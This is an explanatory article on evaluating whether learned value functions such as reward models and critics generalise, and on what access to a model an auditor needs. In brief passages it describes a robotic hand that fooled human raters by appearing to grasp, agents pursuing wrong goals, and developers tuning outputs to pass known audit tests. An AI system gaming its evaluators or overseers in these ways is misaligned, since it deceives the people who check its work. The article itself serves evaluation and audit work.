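# Testing whether a learned value function generalises, and what access to the model the test needs

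## What a learned value function is, and what it means for it to generalise

A learned value function takes a description of a situation and returns a number for how good the situation is. A training procedure fits the function to examples that come with some indication of their worth, adjusting it until its outputs match those indications. Some of these functions estimate a house's price from its features. Others score a question and answer together, and developers of language models use these scores to train their systems. The function may receive the whole text or image of a case (its full input) even when its makers describe its valuations using only a few named fields, such as floor area and postcode (its declared inputs).

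A learned value function generalises if its outputs stay correct in situations unlike the examples it was trained on. This is hard to test because many different functions give the same outputs on those examples but different outputs elsewhere, and because there is often no agreed correct value to compare with in the new situations.

### Reward models and critics

A reward model scores outcomes or answers. Its usual training data are comparisons: a person reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the reason for this format, which is that people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign calibrated scores. To get from comparisons to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the probability of a preference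 to the difference between two scores. For a prompt x, answers A and B, and a score function r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. Training adjusts r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to every score for one prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt, does not change the fit. A score of 2.0 for an answer about medicine and 0.5 for a poem therefore does not mean the medical answer is better. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, recommends judging a reward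 model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

A critic is the part of a reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns from rewards which actions to take) that predicts future reward from the present state. Its target is the expected discounted return:

V(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here s is the state, Rₜ is the reward t steps later, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. The expectation averages over the ways events may unfold while the agent follows its current policy, or way of choosing actions. With γ = 0.9, a single reward of 10 three steps later (R₃) is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 now. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this number has a fixed zero and a fixed unit. It also depends on the policy, so the same state is worth less to an agent that chooses actions badly from there on.

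### Familiar cases, unfamiliar cases and proxies

The reference value of a case is the value it should receive under the test's standard. That standard may be a human judgement, a known reward or a later outcome such as a sale price. The training distribution is the population of cases the training examples came from, and distribution shift is any difference between that population and the cases the function is used on.

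The usual check in machine learning is to set aside some examples at random before training and measure the error on them afterwards. This tests generalisation in a weak sense. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the check as giving a guarantee about average performance on future data from the training distribution. The guarantee does not extend to any other population, so the stronger sense of generalisation, agreement with the reference values under distribution shift, needs separate evidence.

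Using the function can cause shift even if the world doesn't change. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a reward model learns from a fixed set of preferences, while the language model trained on its scores drifts towards new kinds of answers. Similarly, a buyer who searches a whole region for houses that a valuation model values far above the asking price will find odd houses.

A function can do well in training by following a proxy, a feature that tracks the intended value there but may not elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues describe an image classifier for skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they already thought were cancerous, so ink was good evidence of cancer in the training images, but it would be absent for a patient no doctor had examined yet.

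### Wrong order and wrong size

Suppose three answers have reference values 1, 2 and 3. A value function that returns 10, 11 and 500 ranks them correctly but gets the magnitudes badly wrong. One that returns 2, 1 and 3 is off by at most 1 but swaps the first two answers. Which error matters more depends on how the function is used.

Best-of-N sampling draws N candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the top of the ranking matters. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model's quality, is the share of pairs that the model puts in the same order as the reference does. Neither depends on how far apart the scores are.

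A learned value function can pass every test of ranking and still work badly as the reward for training a language model by reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce. The paper's lower bound on the time needed grows as the variance of those scores shrinks (a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold). In a simplified setting, the paper also shows that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can improve the true reward more slowly than one that gets almost every pair wrong.

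A critic's predictions need the right magnitude because the agent adds them to rewards. Suppose one action gives an immediate reward of 5 and leads to a state worth 0, while another gives no reward and leads to a state worth 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second action is worth 5.4 and is the better choice. A critic that halves every value still ranks all states correctly, but the second action's estimated value falls to 2.7, so the agent takes the first.

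Magnitudes also matter when outcomes depend on chance. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. An evaluator always sees actions of type A as worth 1. Actions of type B look worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%, where the evaluator overlooks their merit. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although B averages 4. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that error-free comparisons reveal only an order, which is not enough to choose well when outcomes depend on chance.

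In their analysis, noisy raters are more informative than perfect ones. If raters make more mistakes when two options are close in value, their error rate indicates how close the options are. The Bradley–Terry formula infers distances this way, so their accuracy depends on its assumption about how raters err. Some tests check these distances. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the gap in score between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

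### Underspecification

Three training cases have the descriptions x = 1, 2 and 3 and the values 1, 2 and 3. The function V₁(x) = x fits them perfectly. So does

V₂(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3),

because the added product is zero at all three points. At x = 5 the first function gives 5 and the second gives 5 + 4 × 3 × 2 = 29. A held-out test on the same three points finds no error in either, however often one repeats it. New test cases between 1 and 3 help only a little, since the two functions never differ there by more than 0.39.

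Multiplying the product by any constant c leaves the fit perfect and makes the value at 5 equal to 5 + 24c, so the three examples are compatible with any value at that point. V₂ ranks all cases as V₁ does, because it equals (x − 2)³ + 2, which always increases with x. With c = −1, however, the value at 5 is −19, and a case that V₁ ranks above all the training cases falls below them, so the examples don't determine its rank either.

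D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about equally good held-out performance. Which one it returns depends on the built-in biases of the model and the training method, and on chance factors such as the parameters' random starting values. Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, case counts determine only the growth rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.3 a day both when β = 1.3 and D = 1 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10. But by the model's equations, about 3% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. In their simulations, fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

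The same thing happens with real data and ordinary models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, which differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic variants they used. All performed about equally well on held-out British patients, but their performance varied far more on patients outside that group. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.135, so choosing the predictor that did best on the British patients was hardly better than choosing one at random for the others.

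For reward models, the evidence comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds. On a summarisation task, the 25 largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the usual test barely distinguished them. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 candidate summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time. The arbitrary constants in Bradley–Terry scores don't fully explain such disagreement. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same data whose scores for identical answers still diverged after the researchers allowed for constant offsets.

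More data of the same kind does not fix this. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry formula, Bradley–Terry training recovers the true preferences for the pairs that the data compare. The proof does not cover other pairs. Skalse and colleagues study reward functions that depend on where an action leads. They show that if the consequences of actions change between training and use, a reward function that fits its training environment perfectly can take essentially any values in the new one wherever the consequences differ.

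### Noise and proxies

A learned value function may fail in two ways outside its training distribution. It may become noisy, giving widely different values to nearly identical cases, with errors in no particular direction. Or it may keep giving steady, plausible values that follow a proxy, with errors that are all in the same direction. The average over a large group of cases can still be accurate in the first case, because the errors can cancel out, but not in the second.

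In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction between agents that stop functioning in a new environment and agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. Their example of the second kind is an agent playing the video game CoinRun, which ran to the end of the level when the coin was elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows why the second kind of failure can be worse. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it followed that partner and accumulated negative reward, whereas idling or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

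Reward models can fail systematically too. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models that learned a preference for harmful answers from 1,000 pairs of advice on subjects such as medicine, law and home safety. The preference carried over to open-ended general questions, while a benign control showed no such transfer. Random errors would not produce this result because they have no consistent content to carry over.

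Evaluators often compare several copies of a function and treat disagreement as a warning. This catches errors that differ from copy to copy but misses errors they share. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a single reward model gave a high score to an off-topic reply, and the other models pulled the average down. In the second, every model gave a high score to a long-winded reply that failed to answer the question, so averaging changed nothing. Agreement among copies is weak evidence of correctness when they all learned from the same data. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because two copies may each consistently follow a different proxy.

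### Where the reference value is missing

All of this would be easy to detect with a reference value for every case. Usually there is none, because people train these functions when nobody can write down a formula for the value. Casper and colleagues make this point about reward models. Methods exist for measuring a learned reward against the true one, but developers mostly use reward models when they do not know the true one.

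Human judgement is the common substitute, but it also supplied the training data, so the test tends to repeat the errors of the training. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand whose human raters saw only flat pictures. It learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on screen this looked like grasping. The same raters would have passed it in a test that used the same pictures. Human judgement also gets worse as cases get harder. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% in comparisons of language-model answers, and an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

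Another trained model can stand in for the human. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as the judge in part of their work. They had trained it on the same preferences as the smaller reward models, so it might make the same errors, and they added a second judge that had not been trained on those data.

Critics and house-price models are easier to test, because their predictions can eventually be compared with actual outcomes. But outcomes are available only for houses that sell and states the agent reaches, and the purpose of the test may be to make it safe for the agent to enter unfamiliar states. Malik and colleagues could check some answers exactly, for instance whether a text avoids the letter u. A program can do that without a learned function, but most of what people want from an answer can't be checked this way.

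An evaluator with access to the function still needs another source for the correct values. In the polynomial example, an evaluator who can run V₂ learns that it returns 29 at x = 5, and one who can read its coefficients learns what it returns at every x. Neither learns whether the case at x = 5 should be worth 5, 29 or −19, because that depends on the case and not on the function.

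## Deciding what is being claimed and what the evaluator can access

People who sell or use a learned value function often make claims such as "the model values houses well, even in places it hasn't seen". No test result could refute this, because it leaves open which houses count, how much the model knows about each one, how large an error is too large, and whether a few terrible valuations matter. Suppose all the training houses were in County A. A testable version of the claim might read:

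Version 3 of the model, given the full listing with photographs, has a median error of at most 10% of the sale price for houses that sell on the open market in County B between January and June. Its error exceeds 50% of the sale price for at most one in a hundred of those houses.

### Writing the claim

The example specifies a population outside the training distribution, a version of the model, and a standard for the reference value. The version matters because a retrained model is a different function. The standard is the open-market price, which excludes sales between relatives and houses that never sell.

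The words "given the full listing with photographs" set the resolution of the claim. Suppose the model's declared inputs are floor area, age and postcode, and two houses share all three. One overlooks a river and sells for 500,000, while the other backs onto a railway and sells for 300,000. A model that returns 300,000 for the riverside house and 500,000 for the other is exactly right on average for houses of that description, but wrong by 200,000 about each. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) makes a related point about programs that predict probabilities. If a program receives only a few coarse facts about people, a prediction of 70% can mean that 70% of people of that type have the outcome. If it receives each person's genome or browsing history, everyone is the only member of their type, so there is no group in which to measure a frequency. A claim at full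 resolution therefore needs reference values for individual cases, or a stated way of grouping them.

The error measure should match how the values will be used. Property-tax assessors, who value whole districts at a time, have long separated errors in level from errors in uniformity. Their handbook is the *Standard on Ratio Studies*, which the International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO) approved in 2013. In a ratio study, an analyst divides each property's assessed value by its sale price. The level is the typical ratio, and uniformity is how closely the ratios agree. A 2026 draft revision of the standard gives an example with ratios of 0.82, 0.92, 0.99, 1.05 and 1.15. Their median is 0.99, so the level is almost perfect. The usual measure of uniformity, the coefficient of dispersion, is the average distance from the median as a percentage of the median, which here is about 9.3.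 A model that valued every house at 80% of its price would have a coefficient of 0 and a level of 0.80, so its values would divide a tax bill fairly but mislead a buyer about the price.

The example claim also has separate limits for the typical error and for large misses. If 990 houses in 1,000 have errors of 2% and the other ten have errors of 200%, the average error is just under 4%. A bargain hunter will tend to find those ten, so a claim about the worst case protects them better than a claim about the average. The worst-case claim is harder to test, though, because a random sample of 100 of these houses would miss all ten about a third of the time.

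*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test and compares the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, which stands until the other side overturns it. When the evidence is thin, the choice of presumption can decide the result. Suppose a rule requires a level between 0.90 and 1.10, and a small sample of sales gives 0.85 with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.93. Under IAAO's draft, the analyst can't reliably say that the district has failed, because the interval overlaps the permitted range (the draft asks for more data or other action in such cases). If the district were instead presumed to fail, it wouldn't have shown that it passes. Presuming failure seems better for a claim that a function generalises, because good results on familiar cases are compatible with almost any result on unfamiliar ones.

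### The ladder of access

The claims an evaluator can test also depend on their access to the model. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive five years, and they define four levels of access the board might have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditing techniques by the access each one needs. The two schemes roughly correspond.

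| What the evaluator has | Dwork and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outputs | Sample access | Below the lowest level | Comparing the listed values with reference values |
| Queries through declared inputs | No counterpart | No separate level | Varying one named field at a time; valuing combinations that are not on record |
| Queries on the full input | Oracle access | Black-box access | New test sets; searching for failures by hand or by trial and error |
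| Internal access | Code access | White-box access (grey-box if partial) | Gradient-guided search; study of activations; further training |
| Training data and methods | No counterpart | Outside-the-box access | Checking which test cases are new; tracing faults to the data or the procedure |

In the test that Dwork and colleagues propose, the board receives patient files. The outcome in each file is either what really happened or the result of a coin toss weighted by the program's prediction. The program passes if no test A in some agreed class can tell the real files from the simulated ones:

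|P(A accepts a real file) − P(A accepts a simulated file)| ≤ ε

At the lowest of the four levels, the board sees files and outcomes but no predictions. Suppose the program predicts 0.9 for half the patients and 0.1 for the rest, in a pattern unrelated to anything the board checks, but half of each group survives. The program passes because half the patients survive in both the real and the simulated files. At the next level, recorded outputs, the board also sees the predictions. It finds that only half of the patients with a prediction of 0.9 survived, so the program fails.

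With oracle access, the board can query the program about any patient, including patients outside the sample. Dwork and colleagues prove that this allows much stronger tests for the same computing power. If the board has only records, there is always a fairly simple program that passes, and its size needs to grow only in proportion to the size of the tests and to 1/ε². But when the board can make queries, there are situations in which any program that passes must be far more complex than the tests, under a plausible assumption about the difficulty of a counting problem.

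The proof uses the program's answers on easier cases to check it on harder ones. In a hypothetical series of patient groups, outcomes follow harder and harder rules, but anyone who has the answers for one group can work out the answers for the next. The board lacks the computing power to work out a hard rule from scratch, but it can query the program for the easier answers, combine them, and see whether the result matches the outcome in a file. Simulated outcomes will match reliably only if the program also has the hard rule right. Dwork and colleagues take this as a rigorous basis for the view that auditors need to query a program, not just see a list of its past predictions.

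A program can pass such a test and still be wrong about every patient. This happens if half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, no efficient test can tell which are which, and the program predicts 0.5 for everyone. The theorem concerns how much a test can detect, and the files come from a single population, so it doesn't guarantee that a program that passes will do well under distribution shift.

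Queries through declared inputs should count as a separate level of access. In an online valuation form, for example, the user enters a floor area, an age and a postcode, and the service fills in any other inputs the model needs with defaults or averages. An evaluator can raise the floor area while keeping the postcode fixed, or ask about a combination that no recorded house has. But the form gives the riverside house and the railway house the same value, so the evaluator can't use it to find out how the model would value them from their photographs.

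Evaluators who can query the model on the full input can build new test sets and run what Casper and colleagues call attacks, which are searches for inputs on which the system fails. A person can write these inputs, a program can vary them and keep the ones that cause failures, or the evaluator can find them on another model and try them on this one. Grey-box access adds partial information, such as the probabilities that a language model gives to its possible next words. White-box access covers weights, activations and gradients. Gradients can guide the search because they show which small changes to an input would raise the value fastest. Evaluators can also study what the activations represent, or train the model further to bring out dormant behaviour. How much these methods find in practice is an empirical question.

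Access to training data and methods does not include the other kinds of access. An evaluator who has every training document but can't run the function can't apply even a simple test set. The documents still matter a great deal for testing generalisation, because without them an evaluator may not know which test cases the function was trained on.

### What recorded outputs can establish

Suppose an evaluator has only a list of cases x₁, …, xₙ and the learned function's values for them, V(x₁), …, V(xₙ). The evaluator can find reference values for these cases and measure the function's errors on them. If some of the cases are unlike the training examples, this tests generalisation to those cases. The evaluator can't measure the error on a new case x′, because that error is the difference between V(x′) and the reference value R(x′), and researching the case can supply only R(x′).

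To get round this, the evaluator might fit a surrogate S, a simpler model that reproduces the listed values, and use S(x′) in place of V(x′). Fitting S to 80% of the list and checking it on the other 20% would test the surrogate rather than V, even though it resembles the usual held-out test. A small error would show that S imitates V on cases like those on the list, but not that V is right about them or that S imitates V anywhere else.

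The earlier polynomial V₂ shows how testing a surrogate can give the wrong result. Suppose the record contains only V₂'s values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 1, 2 and 3. An evaluator holds out the third case, fits the line S(x) = x to the first two, and predicts the third exactly. At x = 5, S gives 5 but V₂ gives 29. If the reference value there is 5, the evaluator finds no error and reports that V₂ generalises, although V₂ is off by 24. If the reference value is 29, the evaluator reports an error of 24, although V₂ is correct.

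In general,

S(x′) − R(x′) = [S(x′) − V(x′)] + [V(x′) − R(x′)].

The evaluator can calculate the left-hand side. The first bracket on the right is the surrogate's error in imitating the function, and the second is the error the test is meant to measure. The evaluator can separate the two for a new case with a single query at x′, but not with a list of outputs.

The surrogate would be reliable if the evaluator knew what kind of function V was. For example, if V is a straight line in x, any two recorded cases determine it everywhere. But the recorded values can't establish that V is a straight line, since V₂ also fits them. The evaluator has to learn that from the developer's documents or the function's internals, and so needs more than recorded outputs.

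There is an exception when no new cases can come up. A developer could list every case the claim covers and give each one a value before anyone knows the outcomes, and the evaluator could later compare those values with the outcomes. For this claim, the list is as good as the function, so the evaluator doesn't need to run the model. Property taxation comes close to this arrangement, because an assessor values every parcel in a district as of a fixed date and some of the parcels sell afterwards.

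The conclusion applies only to the cases on the list. It doesn't cover a house built next year, or the value the model would predict for an existing house if it had an extra bedroom. Outcomes also have to come from a fair selection of the listed cases. IAAO warns that sales are not a random sample of properties, and that some kinds of property, such as hospitals, rarely sell. For the same reason, its standards allow conclusions about groups of properties but not about the assessment of an individual one.

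### Sales chasing

The exception also requires that the values stay fixed until the outcomes are in. Property assessors call a failure to do this sales chasing, which the Indiana Administrative Code, using IAAO's definition, describes as using a property's sale to trigger a reappraisal at or near the selling price.

Suppose a district has 1,000 houses, each worth 400,000, and the assessor's model values all of them at 300,000. Fifty houses sell for 400,000, and the assessor raises those fifty to match. A ratio study of the sales now finds a median ratio of 1.00 and no spread. The other 950 houses remain at 0.75, so the owners of the fifty pay a third more tax than their neighbours. The study's arithmetic is correct, but the fifty recorded values are now copies of the sale prices instead of the model's outputs. For a ratio study to be valid, IAAO therefore requires assessors to value sold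 and unsold parcels at the same level and in the same manner.

A district can break this condition without copying any prices. The 2026 draft warns against relying on facts that assessors have only for properties that sold, such as interior condition or remodelling. The model then has more detailed data on sold houses than on unsold ones, so its accuracy on sold houses is weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest. According to the draft, overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training sales, can have the same practical effect as chasing.

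IAAO says the best remedy is to choose sales that came too late for the assessor to use. If the valuation date is 1 January, the analyst takes sales after that date, or after the last day the assessor could change values, and adjusts the prices for market changes. In a split-sample check, the analyst runs one ratio study on earlier sales and another on later ones. If the first study's results are significantly better, the assessor has probably been chasing sales, and only the second study is valid.

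Other checks compare sold properties with unsold ones. If assessed values rose by 10% for houses that sold and 4% for similar houses that didn't, the assessor has probably treated them differently. These comparisons require values for every property, which oversight agencies don't always have. An agency with data only on sales can still look for results that are too good. In a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5%, about 31% of ratios fall within two percentage points of the mean, and many valuers think even this much agreement is unachievable in most markets. The draft therefore treats a higher concentration as a strong sign of chasing if the sample has at least 30 sales.

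The draft also suggests building an independent model to predict what unsold houses would sell for, and comparing their assessed values with its predictions. Unlike the surrogate described above, this model stands in for the missing sale price, not for the assessor's valuation, which is already on the list. Its predictions can still be wrong in the same way as the assessor's valuations, so the draft recommends a different type of model, a separate analyst and independently handled data to make this less likely.

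Some of this is law in Indiana, where the Administrative Code allows conclusions about unsold parcels only if assessors treat them like sold ones. The code also directs local assessors to consider using at least one of IAAO's detection procedures. IAAO has not finished revising the standard, and its *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that a third draft was still pending in July.

AI developers can do something similar. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows an auditor's tests can change a system's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaws. Fresh queries guard against this in the same way that later sales do, because the developer hasn't had a chance to adjust to them.

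### Are queries enough?

Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access. They argue that it produces the least ambiguous evidence. If an auditor submits a case and receives a bad value, the system produced that value, whereas people can still dispute how a flaw in the training data or code affects the finished system's behaviour. Auditors can also run such tests before deployment and on hypothetical cases. An auditor of house valuations could describe an unusual house and see the system's valuation without waiting years for one to sell.

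They also argue that querying a model poses less risk to trade secrets and privacy, because the company doesn't have to hand over its code or data. The same test also works on any architecture, which they say makes repeated audits cheaper. If a developer replaces a linear formula with a neural network, the old test cases and error limits still apply, but an analysis of the model's internals would have to start again.

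According to Cen and Alur, black-box access can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and it may not supply what someone needs for a legal claim. They suggest setting up the hypothesis test first and then asking what further evidence it requires. They think this will often be much less than the entire training pipeline.

Casper and colleagues instead emphasise what auditors can miss when they can only query a system. Because the number of possible inputs is vast, an auditor has to guess which ones are worth trying, and the findings depend on those guesses. Queries also test the whole system rather than the model alone. If a valuation service corrects some of its model's outputs before showing them, an auditor who sees only the final values can't tell how good the model is. They respond to the argument about security by saying that auditors can have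 most of the benefits of internal access without being able to copy the model. For example, an auditor can run any procedure on the model remotely while the parameters stay with the developer. Other arrangements rely on secure rooms or on legal penalties for leaks.

How much these arguments matter for a learned value function depends on the claim. If the claim is about average error over a stated population at full resolution, the only access the evaluator needs to the function is the ability to query it on the full input. Internal access would not make a measured V(x′) more accurate, and the remaining difficulty is getting good reference values. If the claim is that the function never fails badly, the evaluator has to search for failures, and gradients or access to the training data could help substantially. For both claims, recorded outputs are inadequate unless they cover every case, and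 queries through a form are inadequate unless the form's fields are the function's full input.

### Access in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request more than the ability to query a model. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks) to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks, according to the summary on its *Article 92* page. It can appoint independent experts to do this. A Commission implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, restates the Commission's power to request access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send queries to another, "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The regulation also sets out the technical means by which developers must give access and how the Commission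 selects experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

Source code alone does not give an evaluator full internal access, because it describes how a neural network's calculation runs, while the numbers that determine the outputs are in the weights. The law firm CMS reported that a draft of the regulation would let the Commission require access to model weights and hosting infrastructure as well. Article 92 names only APIs and source code and leaves the other technical means open.

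These powers belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints. Other outside evaluators largely depend on developers to grant them access, although Cen and Alur note that the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers special access to some data and systems. When Casper and colleagues surveyed voluntary audits of leading AI systems in early 2024, the publicly known ones relied on black-box queries and limited documentation, such as model cards, the short summaries that developers publish. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives developers a reason to provide more access, since external evaluations are one way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The Commission has been consulting experts on the qualifications and independence that such evaluators should have.

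An evaluator with generous access to a language model may still have no access to the learned value function used to train it. That function is the reward model, a separate model that scored answers during training, and the language model's API doesn't return its scores. Querying the language model shows what kind of behaviour the training produced, but not what value the reward model would give to an answer the evaluator chooses. Testing that requires access to the reward model itself, and the wording of Article 92 leaves unclear whether the Commission could demand it.

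## Testing the function on new cases

An evaluator who can query a learned value function on its full input can test it directly on unfamiliar cases. The evaluator decides which kinds of unfamiliar cases the claim covers, collects some, and finds a reference value for each without using the function. The evaluator then runs the function on those cases and compares its outputs with the reference values. Reporting separate results for cases near the training data and cases far from it is better than reporting a single average, which depends on how many of each the evaluator happened to collect.

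### Choosing the shift and collecting cases

A reward model receives a prompt and an answer, and either can be unfamiliar. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) use the term prompt shift for prompts that differ from those in training. Response shift means that the prompts are of the same kind but the answers come from a different source, such as a newer language model. Many test sets mix the two, so it is unclear which one caused a fall in accuracy. To separate them, Lin and colleagues changed one part at a time. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, both labelled by the same people. For response shift, they kept the prompts of a training dataset and generated new answers with other language models.

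Several tests, each further from the training data than the last, are more informative than a single one. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a reward model that scores a robot's progress from camera images and a written instruction. When the researchers reworded the instructions, the share of pairs the model ordered correctly fell by only 0.002. In a harder test, a model whose training included opening a drawer scored attempts to close it. The researchers attribute its errors to random movements, for which the true reward is almost always zero but the model gave other scores. They had no reference values for tests on a real robot, so they could only inspect those scores by eye.

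The number of cases limits how small a drop the test can detect. For a reward model that orders about 70% of pairs correctly, accuracy measured on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The difference between two separate sets of 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 2 points, so a real drop of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. Testing the same pairs in a familiar and an altered form gives a more precise comparison. Public benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 provide ready-made cases, though the function may have been trained on some of them.

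Reference values should come from a source that doesn't share the function's errors, but this can conflict with keeping the same standard in training and testing. In the response-shift test by Lin and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 judged the new answers by the same procedure that had produced the training labels, so a drop in accuracy can't come from a change of judge. However, if GPT-4 favours long answers in both training and testing, a reward model that has learned the same bias will pass. An evaluator could check for this by having people label some of the same cases.

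### Ranking accuracy and calibration

Besides ranking accuracy, the evaluator can measure calibration, which is whether the function's confidence matches its success rate. For a reward model, the confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability that the answer it scores higher is the preferred one. A calibrated model correctly ranks about 80% of the pairs on which its confidence is 80%.

Nobody can check this on a single pair, so evaluators sort the pairs into bins by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the bins, weighted by the number of pairs in each:

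ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a test has 100 pairs. In 60 of them the average confidence is 90%, but the model is right about only 48, or 80%. In the other 40 the average confidence is 60%, and the model is right about 26, or 65%. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, which the ECE doesn't show.

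A model that guesses at random with a confidence of 50% has an ECE of zero, so an evaluator has to report accuracy as well. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel inside a bin, as they can inside any category. In a small bin, chance alone can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a bin holds ten pairs with a confidence of 80%, a perfectly calibrated model will get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time. The other 70% of the time, its accuracy in that bin will differ from its confidence by at least 10 points.

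Developers can improve calibration without changing the ranking. In temperature scaling, which *Rewarding DINO* uses, they divide every score difference by the same constant. For example, dividing a difference of 1.5 by 2 lowers the confidence from 82% to 68%. They choose the constant on familiar cases, and a test under shift shows whether it still works on unfamiliar ones.

For a critic or a house-price model, the evaluator can measure the size of the errors directly.

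### An early result on one reward model

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured both quantities under shift. They tested one public reward model on pairs of summaries from a dataset it had trained on. Each prompt contained the text to summarise. To create a shift, they machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

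| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy much more than translating the prompts did. Guessing would give 50%, so the loss of 6.6 points is about 30% of the model's advantage over chance. The model was also badly calibrated on familiar cases, where its confidence and accuracy differed by 14.5 points on average.

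The small effect of the prompts may not be a good sign. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, and even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than they expected. A model that can still choose the better summary when the original text is nonsense is probably relying on features of the summary itself, such as fluency. Because fluency is only a proxy, a model that relies on it won't detect when a well-written summary describes something the text never said.

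In this second experiment, they also varied the distance gradually. As they altered more words in the summaries, accuracy fell before confidence did, so calibration was worst for moderately altered summaries. For heavily altered ones, confidence had fallen as far as accuracy, and calibration was better than on the unaltered English. Results on the translated summaries were similar to those on summaries with about 15% of their words altered, so the translations belong to the moderate range, where the model was overconfident.

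The good calibration on the most heavily altered texts is hard to interpret, because LeVine and colleagues say it is unclear whether the original preference labels still hold for them. If most of the words in two summaries are random, neither is better, and any function will agree with the old label about half the time. Low confidence is then appropriate, but the test no longer measures whether the function values summaries correctly. LeVine and colleagues also say their alterations don't represent any real shift.

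Labels can become doubtful in realistic tests too. A rater who can compare two summaries of a Reddit post may be unable to compare two long proofs. An evaluator could collect new labels at each distance and report how often independent raters agree. Where they agree little more than half the time, low accuracy reflects the unreliability of the labels as much as the quality of the function.

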